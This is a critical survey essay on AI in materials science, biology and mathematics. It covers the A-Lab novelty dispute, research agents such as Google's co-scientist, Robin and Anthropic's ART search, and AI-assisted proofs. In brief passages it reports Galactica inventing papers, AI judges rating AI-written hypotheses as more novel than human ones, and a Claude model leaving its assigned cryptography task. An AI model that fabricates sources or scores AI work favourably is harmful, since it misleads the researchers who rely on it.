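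Researchers usually identify a compound by Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing until the calculated pattern best matches the measured one. A good match is not proof, because different structures can produce almost the same pattern. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known compounds fit the pattern less well.

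### Atomic disorder

A crystal is disordered if two elements share some of its positions at random, even if the positions themselves form a regular framework. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, in which every position belongs to one element, because disorder takes a lot of computation to model. An ordered version of a disordered crystal that chemists already know can therefore look like a new material in the database.

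Heat favors disorder. If a fraction *x* of the shared positions holds one element and the rest hold another, random mixing lowers the free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, by

−kT × (x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x))

for each shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. One of the A-Lab's targets was Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, a compound of zinc, nickel, antimony and oxygen. Nickel and antimony occupy 6 of every 21 positions in it, and a third of those 6 hold antimony. At 1,000 °C, complete mixing lowers the free energy by 0.070 eV per shared position, or 0.020 eV per atom of the whole crystal. By comparison, GNoME's average error is 0.011 eV per atom, and the A-Lab accepted targets up to 0.010 eV above the hull. DFT calculations at absolute zero leave this effect out, and it is large enough to change which version is stable.

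### One compound from the critique

For Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, the database predicted an ordered structure with a strong X-ray diffraction peak at 17.9°. At a common laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, that peak corresponds to layers 4.95 ångströms apart. An antimony atom has 51 electrons and a nickel atom has 28, so diffraction should easily show whether the two occupy separate positions. If they are mixed, the peak is much weaker.

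The A-Lab's measured pattern lacked the strong peak and closely matched that of a disordered compound another group had reported in 2003. The A-Lab team's published structure file also had nickel and antimony mixed, unlike the target. The robots had therefore probably made a known material, along with some impurities.

In other cases, X-rays could not show whether the compound was new. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ contains tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons, so its ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray patterns. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues prefer this known compound because it is the simpler explanation. That is a sensible rule for claims of discovery, but it does not prove that the ordered version was absent.

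The critique covers 43 compounds, including two that the A-Lab team made with human help. The team had classed 36 of them as full successes. For 24 of those 36, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a disordered version was already known. The A-Lab team's fits to the X-ray data were very poor for half of the 36, and some missed large peaks. Leeman and colleagues accepted only three of the 43 as the predicted compounds, all of which other groups had already reported, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, so they don't present their own fits as definitive.

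### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab team, replied to early criticism in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had no doubt that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples," but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist not involved in the dispute, told the magazine that the approach deserved prominent publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made.

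Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand for a correction in *Nature* (*Author Correction*, 2026), and reviewers checked the new analysis. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 reported successes, it upheld 36 and called four inconclusive.

| | Original paper | Leeman and colleagues | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
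| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (43 with human help) | 3 at most | 36, and 4 inconclusive |
| New to science | Yes, by its title | None | No longer claimed |

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty, saying that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and that readers had misinterpreted it. That explanation is generous to the original paper, which had "novel materials" in its title. They changed the phrase to "inorganic materials" and acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. They also admit that many samples contain prominent by-products and that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively.

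The team still disputes the claim that the A-Lab failed to make its targets, saying that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included. But the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. This means the team can count a sample as a success even if Leeman and colleagues consider it a long-known material. They reject the rule because order affects a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

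The looser rule is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a compound of a given composition and framework, but it is too loose for testing whether the predicted crystals exist, because they were predicted to be ordered. The A-Lab therefore has a real technical result but no verified discovery of a new material. Its experiments took 17 days, and the argument over what they had produced lasted more than two years. Leeman and colleagues point out that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis.

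### Choosing which predictions to try

Since 2023, researchers have tried to estimate which calculated crystals a laboratory could make. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, trained a filter on the structures of crystals that people had made. It passed 92,310 of 554,054 GNoME candidates, or 17%. The filter passed only 11 of the 17 candidates they list as matching crystals already made in laboratories, so it may reject many crystals that people can make. It is harder to count the crystals it wrongly passes, because there is no large record of failed attempts, so the 92,310 are best treated as a shortlist.

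Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, compared proposals with 167,500 entries in the ICSD. They grouped the known crystals into families by structure and found that 83% of new formulas belonged to existing families. About 61% of the crystals that people reported after 2010 fell within families known by that year, compared with 36% of a public sample from GNoME and about 47% of a small sample from MatterGen, a Microsoft generator. The figure for theoretical crystals in the Materials Project was also 36%, so the gap seems to come from calculation in general rather than from AI.

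This result doesn't necessarily contradict Cheetham and Seshadri's finding that GNoME's entries are mostly variations on known crystals. 39% of the real crystals also fell outside the known families, so falling outside doesn't mean that a crystal has no known relative. None of the 5,000 GNoME crystals in the sample shared a formula with an ICSD entry from after 1980. This is less surprising given that GNoME's developers had excluded most formulas already in the databases.

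MatterGen generates crystals to match a requested property. In 2025 its developers reported a laboratory test of one proposal, TaCr₂O₆. They had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. However, the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a known compound already in MatterGen's training data. The measurement shows that MatterGen can roughly hit a target property, but it is doubtful that the material is new, for the same reason as with the A-Lab's materials.

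### Tests of usefulness

Predictions of useful properties also need experimental tests. Vepa (2026), in *Computational references are not experiments*, tested a model that predicts the voltages of sodium battery materials, after setting the criteria for success. The model's average error on six known materials was 0.67 volts, well above the 0.30 volts acceptable for screening. Part of the problem was the Materials Project's calculated voltages, which are used to judge such models. They were about 0.54 volts below the measured voltages for the two materials where a comparison was possible. The samples are tiny, the measured voltages may be somewhat too high, and none of the materials came from GNoME. Still, the test shows how a model can match calculated voltages but not measured ones.

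Vepa also looked for measurements of 26 sodium phosphates listed in a database of calculated battery materials, but none had a published average voltage that could serve as a test. At least 70% of the supposedly new sodium compounds the project had set out to find were already in the literature.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that automated laboratories separately report the numbers of attempted experiments, valid experiments and independently confirmed claims. The A-Lab attempted 353 experiments, and no new materials from it have been independently confirmed.

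Other researchers now screen GNoME's candidates for crystals that a laboratory could make and compare them with proposals from other sources, but none of their studies reports a working battery, chip or superconductor made from one of these crystals. The best-known study of AI's effect on industrial materials research cannot serve as evidence of usefulness either, because MIT has disowned it. However, three years is a short time to develop a new material. Researchers identified lithium cobalt oxide as a battery material in 1980, and Sony did not sell batteries containing it until 1991.

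## Language models and research agents in the laboratory sciences

GNoME only predicts the energies of crystals. The promise of language models was broader, because they can work with any science that people have written down. On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta said Galactica could summarize research, solve math problems, and write encyclopedia articles and scientific code.

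Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica within three days. Users had found that it invented papers, attributed them to real scientists, and wrote a fluent article about the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at a Max Planck Institute, tried it on subjects he knew and said it was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative."

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, and a made-up reference in the right format can be as likely a continuation as a real one. Meta had put a warning about this on the website for its model, Galactica. In one test, Galactica recalled 68% of the equations, compared with 49% for OpenAI's GPT-3. But it didn't check its statements against any source, so careful readers had to redo the literature search it was supposed to save them. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later with the same fault, but OpenAI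 had not presented it as a tool for science.

### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. The model writes a request, such as a search for papers on a gene or a piece of code to run. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This partly solves Galactica's problem of inventing references, because an agent can look them up, though it can still misread what it finds.

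Jedlička's *Quo Vadis?* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants, which wait for a person's next question, and from hybrid systems such as the A-Lab, which also control laboratory equipment. Most agents in biology are teams of models with different roles. Some read the literature and propose hypotheses, others criticize and rank them, and the system then suggests an experiment to test the best ones. In the most complete versions, another agent analyzes the data and the cycle starts again.

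Ranking matters a great deal because a laboratory can test only a few of the ideas that a model can generate. Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, and their ratings change as chess players' do. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ)/400))

and its new rating is

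Rₐ + K × (S − E)

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If it loses and *K* is 32, it drops by 24 points.

The rating measures how often the judge prefers an idea, so it is useful only if the judge tends to prefer better ideas. Google tested the rating on hard science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. A new hypothesis has no known answer to compare it with, and testing it in a laboratory is slow and expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still "often anecdotal."

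### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced the co-scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper about it in May 2026. The best-known test used a question that José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had already answered in unpublished work.

The question was about pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. These pieces of DNA make their own heads but no tails. The group wanted to know how the same pieces get into many species of bacteria when most phages infect only a narrow range. Its experiments showed that the heads can join to tails from phages of different species, and the tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

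The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background papers. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was essentially the right answer. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

New Scientist then reported that the background material included a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, which had shown that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. The co-scientist only had to add that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Penadés acknowledged that the parts of the answer had already been published, but said that the system had put them together. His group had read the same papers and had not seen the answer at first, so the last step was not trivial, though it was much smaller than the first news reports implied.

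Those reports also compared the system's two days with the group's ten years. The comparison is unfair because part of the ten years went into producing the papers that the co-scientist read, and much of the rest went into experiments. Without the experiments, nobody would have known which of the five hypotheses was correct. The finding, which the group published in *Cell* in 2025, is well verified, but the co-scientist did not help verify it.

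At Stanford, Gary Peltz asked the AI co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. His laboratory tested drugs against three targets that it proposed and two that Peltz had picked himself, using small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Drugs for two of the co-scientist's targets reduced scarring, while drugs for Peltz's targets did not. Five targets are too few to show whether the co-scientist picks better targets than Peltz does. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotech company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis.

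In the other test, Google's collaborators tried drugs the AI had suggested on leukemia cells. Several slowed the cells' growth, including KIRA6, which had no earlier evidence of working against this leukemia. This is an early result, since many compounds that harm cancer cells in a dish never help patients. In all three tests, people chose the question and did the experiments, and in the two drug tests they also chose which suggestions to test.

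### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, which the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse announced in May 2025, went further than the co-scientist because it also analyzed the results of the experiments it suggested. *Nature* published the papers on the two systems together. Blekhman quotes FutureHouse's head, Sam Rodriques, as saying that AI will "massively accelerate the pace of science."

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin's literature agents proposed treating the disease by helping this layer swallow more, and ranked drugs that might do so. Scientists tested ten of them on cultured cells, and an agent called Finch analysed the measurements. The best compound blocked the enzyme ROCK. Robin then suggested an experiment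 to see which genes the compound affected, and proposed more drugs to test. One of these, ripasudil, worked better than the first compound. It also blocks ROCK, and doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma.

FutureHouse says the project took two and a half months from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper. People did all the laboratory work, and Finch needed careful instructions from specialists to produce reliable analyses. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed using cells taken directly from eye tissue and real fragments of light-sensing cells. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead, because they were quicker and easier to get. A cell that swallows more beads may not clear more of the waste that builds up in a diseased eye.

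Ripasudil's effect is therefore a real finding in cultured cells, but it is far from a treatment. The second round partly supported the first, since two drugs that block the same enzyme had similar effects, but the same laboratory ran both rounds. The idea was also closer to earlier work than it sounds, because researchers had already tested ROCK blockers in mice with the wet form of the disease.

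The same comment suggests a cheap test of Robin's ranking, which is to include two or three low-ranked drugs in each screen. If they succeeded as often as the top-ranked drugs over many screens, the ranking would not be helping the laboratory choose better candidates.

FutureHouse's later system, Kosmos, was released with the claim that it does six months of research in a day. Blekhman notes that this figure comes from early users' estimates. Outside scientists who checked statements in its reports judged 79% of them accurate overall, but only 58% of those that interpreted the findings. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79% chance of being accurate, the chance that all five are accurate is less than one in three.

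### Anthropic's 950 agents

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic reported the first result from its new biology laboratory. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Dario Amodei called it a "Claude-led discovery," referring to the company's language model.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search by AI agents. Scientists gave them a single brief, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. Together, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 protein families that might work with them and sent the scientists 19 reports.

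One agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual phage enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye." It counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers on them before reporting the pattern to the scientists. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

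In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that the way the agent found the pattern matters. Standard software looks for features specified in advance, so it misses other oddities. Human experts notice these but can't read billions of sequences. If agents can spot unexpected features at that scale, they remove a bottleneck in this kind of work.

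Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats are copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. In data already published on one phage, these made up up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make that much of something useless. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does. The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared on bioRxiv in October.

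Some biologists objected to the word "discovery." O'Donnell (2026) reports in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* that one of them wrote, in a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The history of CRISPR supports this. Researchers in Japan described its repeats in 1987, but experiments did not show that they belong to an immune system until 20 years later, and scientists took another five years to turn it into a tool. A more recent comparison is TIGR-Tas, a family of systems that Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT found partly with a protein language model. It also has regular repeats and occurs mostly in phages. The McGovern Institute, where Zhang works, reports that his team went on to show that the repeats encode RNA guides. Anthropic has not reached that stage with ART,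 though Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing."

Who found the pattern first is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had worked on these systems for four years without publishing. He had also used Claude heavily and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as Recul reports. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its biologists had no access to such records, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

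If Mestre's drafts describe the same systems, he saw them first, whether or not Claude learned anything from him. Dated copies of the drafts would settle whether he was first, but outsiders can't yet compare his work with Anthropic's. It is harder to find out whether his work reached the model, which would be data leakage. The agents' logs show one agent working from raw DNA to the pattern, which fits Anthropic's account, but logs can't show everything a model absorbed in training. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests.

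### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's ideas

These three projects are hand-picked successes, so they don't show how good a typical AI hypothesis is. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that question more systematically in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that AI had derived from their own papers.

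The team first used a model to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses, then discarded material that gave the hypotheses away. Next, 26 language models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each scientist received five hypotheses that differed as much as possible and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the scientist's willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

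Scientists were most willing to pursue ideas they thought likely to be true. Each additional point in an idea's rated probability of being true was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Frequently cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI's ideas, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true.

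The models rarely proposed that an expected effect does not exist. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and for 90.6% of those papers, no model did. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because negative results are scarce in the published literature. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors', while those of simpler chat models tended to resemble one another.

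The results on automated judges matter most for research agents. Bao and colleagues gave three AI systems the same instructions as the scientists and compared their ratings. The correlation did not exceed 0.35 on any measure, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. Scientists rated weak ideas harshly, whereas the models gave nearly everything a score somewhat above the middle. Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human ones 4.36.

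The co-scientist's tournament compares ideas in pairs, which works a little better. When Bao and colleagues asked models which of two hypotheses was more novel, the models agreed with the scientist 53 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeated matches would help if the errors were random. A model that is right 60% of the time, independently in each match, would pick the better of two ideas in about 98% of best-of-101 contests. But if its choices are consistently biased toward a certain style of writing, it will repeat the same mistake, and more matches will only make the ranking look more certain.

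Only about one in 18 of the study's invitations led to a response, though respondents resembled the other invitees on the characteristics the team could check. The scientists did not rate human and AI hypotheses side by side, so their preference between the two is unknown. Nobody tested the ideas in a laboratory, and a scientist who rejects an unfamiliar idea may be wrong about it. The named judges are also 2025 models, well behind those of late 2026. Better judges are possible in any case, since a fairly small model that the team trained on the scientists' preferences did up to 27% better than leading judge models and agreed with the scientists more than reviewers usually agree with one another.

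### Whose discovery is it?

In all three projects, people set the question and did the laboratory work, but the division of labor in between varied.

| Step | AI co-scientist | Robin | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Reading the literature | AI, with some papers from people | AI | AI |
| Proposing and ranking ideas | AI | AI | AI |
| Deciding what to test | Mostly people | AI, with changes by people | People, from 19 AI reports |
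| Running experiments | People | People | People |
| Analyzing laboratory results | People | AI, with instructions from people | People |

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in knowledge, and that a system can do this without abilities such as general understanding and awareness of its own thinking. They reject the view, which they call cognitivism, that a discoverer must have these abilities. On that view, current AI systems lack them, so the credit for a discovery belongs to the people who use the systems.

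Their position fits some human discoveries too. Alexander Fleming gets credit for penicillin because he recognized that a mold was killing bacteria, although he noticed it by accident and did not turn it into a medicine. By the same standard, an agent that notices a pattern, checks that it was previously unknown and reports it has done at least part of what people normally call discovering. Jedlička goes further, arguing that human scientists no longer necessarily provide the main knowledge or creative contribution.

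The practical objection is that whoever poses a good question has already supplied much of the answer. Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well if experts direct them. He also pointed out that four of the ART preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Two of them, Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, had earlier helped discover another natural system for rearranging DNA. They knew that reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives the agents more credit, because they started from a broad direction and identified what mattered in the data on their own.

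Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Anthropic could give the same agents to people with no background in the field, and give its own experts the same database and ordinary software. If the novices also found systems like ART and the experts without agents did not, most of the credit for spotting ART would belong to the agents. The reverse result would favor Finkelstein. Neither result would show whether the agents understood what they had found, which is what a cognitivist cares about.

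For ART, the available evidence supports crediting Claude with noticing the pattern, unless it learned of this from Mestre. The evidence also supports crediting the scientists with choosing where to look and showing that the repeats produce RNA. Working out what ART does would be a separate discovery, and probably a more important one.

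## Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any laboratory science. Mathematicians can confirm a proof without experiments, and software can now check many proofs for them, whereas nobody yet knows what ART does because the experiments will take time. In 2022, AI's best-known mathematical result was a slightly faster way to multiply small matrices. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in the field.

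### AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes 8 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. His method also multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, if each matrix is treated as four 2 × 2 blocks. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor, described in *Nature* in October 2022, searched for such methods by playing a game in which the goal was to use as few moves as possible. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

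FunSearch, which DeepMind published in December 2023, used a language model to write short programs. An ordinary program scored what each one produced, and the model then tried to improve on the best. One result was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line (counting lines that wrap around the edges), up from the previous record of 496. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve did the same with longer programs. It found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems and said it matched the best known answer in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

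All three systems looked for an object that a computer could score, such as a large set of points. Much of mathematics instead requires a proof, for example that no recipe with fewer multiplications exists. Language models got much better at writing proofs in 2025, when several reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Two of them wrote their proofs for the proof checker Lean, according to the timeline on Lean's website.

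### The Erdős problems that people had already solved

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." On his site, "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

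The answers were correct but not new. Finding them was useful, since solutions to old problems can sit unnoticed in obscure journals for decades. But a literature search is a much weaker achievement than the one Weil announced. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is new.

### How a proof checker works

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem in a precise language and then a proof in which every step applies a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even goes like this:

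1. If *a* and *b* are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers *m* and *n*.
2. So a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, *a* + *b* fits the definition of an even number.

Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow. A small core program, the kernel, does the final check, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof makes an error much less likely to get through.

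Translating a proof into Lean used to be the slow part of checking it by computer. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own proofs, which he was unsure of. Johan Commelin, who took on the job, thought it might take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). He and his collaborators finished in July 2022.

AI has made it much faster to translate proofs into a form that computers can check. The company Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, which would take a specialist about six years to check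 at ten pages per working day. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anyone with a big enough computer can now repeat the check.

People still have to check that the theorem proved in Lean is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for the counting numbers includes 0, so a version of the theorem that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots this in seconds, but Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for the most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right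 is that Axiom's code proves it, which is sensible because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

With Lean, people therefore need to read only a proof's definitions instead of the whole proof. Lean also gives AI systems an immediate and accurate signal of success. Koller regards such a signal as the condition for fast progress, and drug research lacks one.

### The main results of 2026

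| Question | Answer | Announced | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can any method substantially beat the textbook ones for 3SUM and shortest paths? | Yes | October 5 | Anthropic |
| Must the time to solve 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, grow exponentially? | No | Late October | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Is quantum Yang–Mills theory mathematically well defined in four dimensions? | Yes | October 26 | OpenAI |
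| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | November 20 | Anthropic |
| Is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true? | No | November 24 | OpenAI |
| Is there a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming? | Yes | November 24 | OpenAI |

Experts had expected the opposite answer in some cases. In about 2024, one of the two theorists who write the blog Computational Complexity drafted a post on 3SUM and shortest paths. In the draft, the theorist wrote that most people believed nobody could substantially beat the textbook methods, and agreed with them. The blog published the draft two years later, deliberately leaving it out of date, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

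### Faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to 0. Trying every triple takes on the order of n³ steps. The textbook method sorts the list, picks one number and looks for the other two with a pointer at each end of the remaining list.

To find three numbers that add up to zero in the sorted list −7, −3, 1, 2, 5, 8, the search can start with −7 and look for two others that add up to 7. The outermost remaining pair, −3 and 8, gives 5, which is too small, so the search replaces −3 with the next number up, 1. Now 1 and 8 give 9, which is too large, so it replaces 8 with the next number down, 5. The pair 1 and 5 gives 6, so it replaces 1 with 2, and 2 and 5 give 7. In a list of *n* numbers, each choice of first number takes at most *n* moves, so the whole search takes about n² steps. The related problem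 of finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places takes about n³ steps.

For decades researchers could reduce these running times only slightly, without lowering the exponents 2 and 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Their method relies on earlier work that turned both problems into a question about matrices. Suppose *X* has *N* rows and *D* columns, *Y* has *D* rows and *N* columns, and *D* is much smaller than *N*. The product of *X* and *Y* has N² entries, but the problem needs only N²/√D of them. Each entry takes about *D* steps to compute on its own, so computing them one at a time takes

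N²/√D × D = N² × √D

steps. It is quicker to compute the whole product by a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which takes slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm takes only about N²/D^0.063, less than one step for each entry of the full product.

Coppersmith's method repeatedly splits a large multiplication into smaller ones, forming a tree. The new algorithm skips any branch that no wanted entry needs. This saves significant work because each entry shares all but its final branch with many other entries.

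An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some proposals in the theory of cryptography. The model instead found this algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (fragments of words) without human input. Anthropic then showed it to Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it, extended it to further problems and replaced one of Claude's arguments with results already in the literature. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean.

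Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also come close earlier, when they tried the same kind of approach with other matrix identities and failed. Other researchers had spent years linking 3SUM and shortest paths to dozens of further problems, mainly to argue that all of these were hard. The problems that can be efficiently reduced to 3SUM or shortest paths now have faster methods too, including one used to compare RNA structures. For the rest, whether faster methods exist is an open question again. For example, nobody knows a substantially faster way to find out whether any three of *n* points lie on a line.

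### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. Mathematicians estimate how many there are up to *x* with a formula called li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to *x*. For a million it gives 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on this error. If P(x) is the actual number of primes, then for every *x* above 2,657,

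|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln x / 25.13

For a million, the limit is 550.

Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians can extend to almost all complex numbers *s*. Apart from a simple, well-understood set, each point where the function equals zero adds a wave to the error in the estimate. The height of the wave grows roughly like xʳ, where *r* is the real part of that point. Riemann proposed that *r* is always 1/2. A single exception with *r* = 0.6 could make the error around x = 10²⁰ about a hundred times as large. Computers had confirmed trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

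On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), it consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checkers had accepted the proof.

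Alpöge did more to guide the search than anyone did for 3SUM. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he started from a simpler mathematical setting and steered toward one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the real Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already done most of that work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, by writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Lean's main library, whose contents human experts check. The formal statement behind the Riemann proof is therefore more reliable than the one behind Axiom's classification,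 although the Riemann proof is a much more surprising result.

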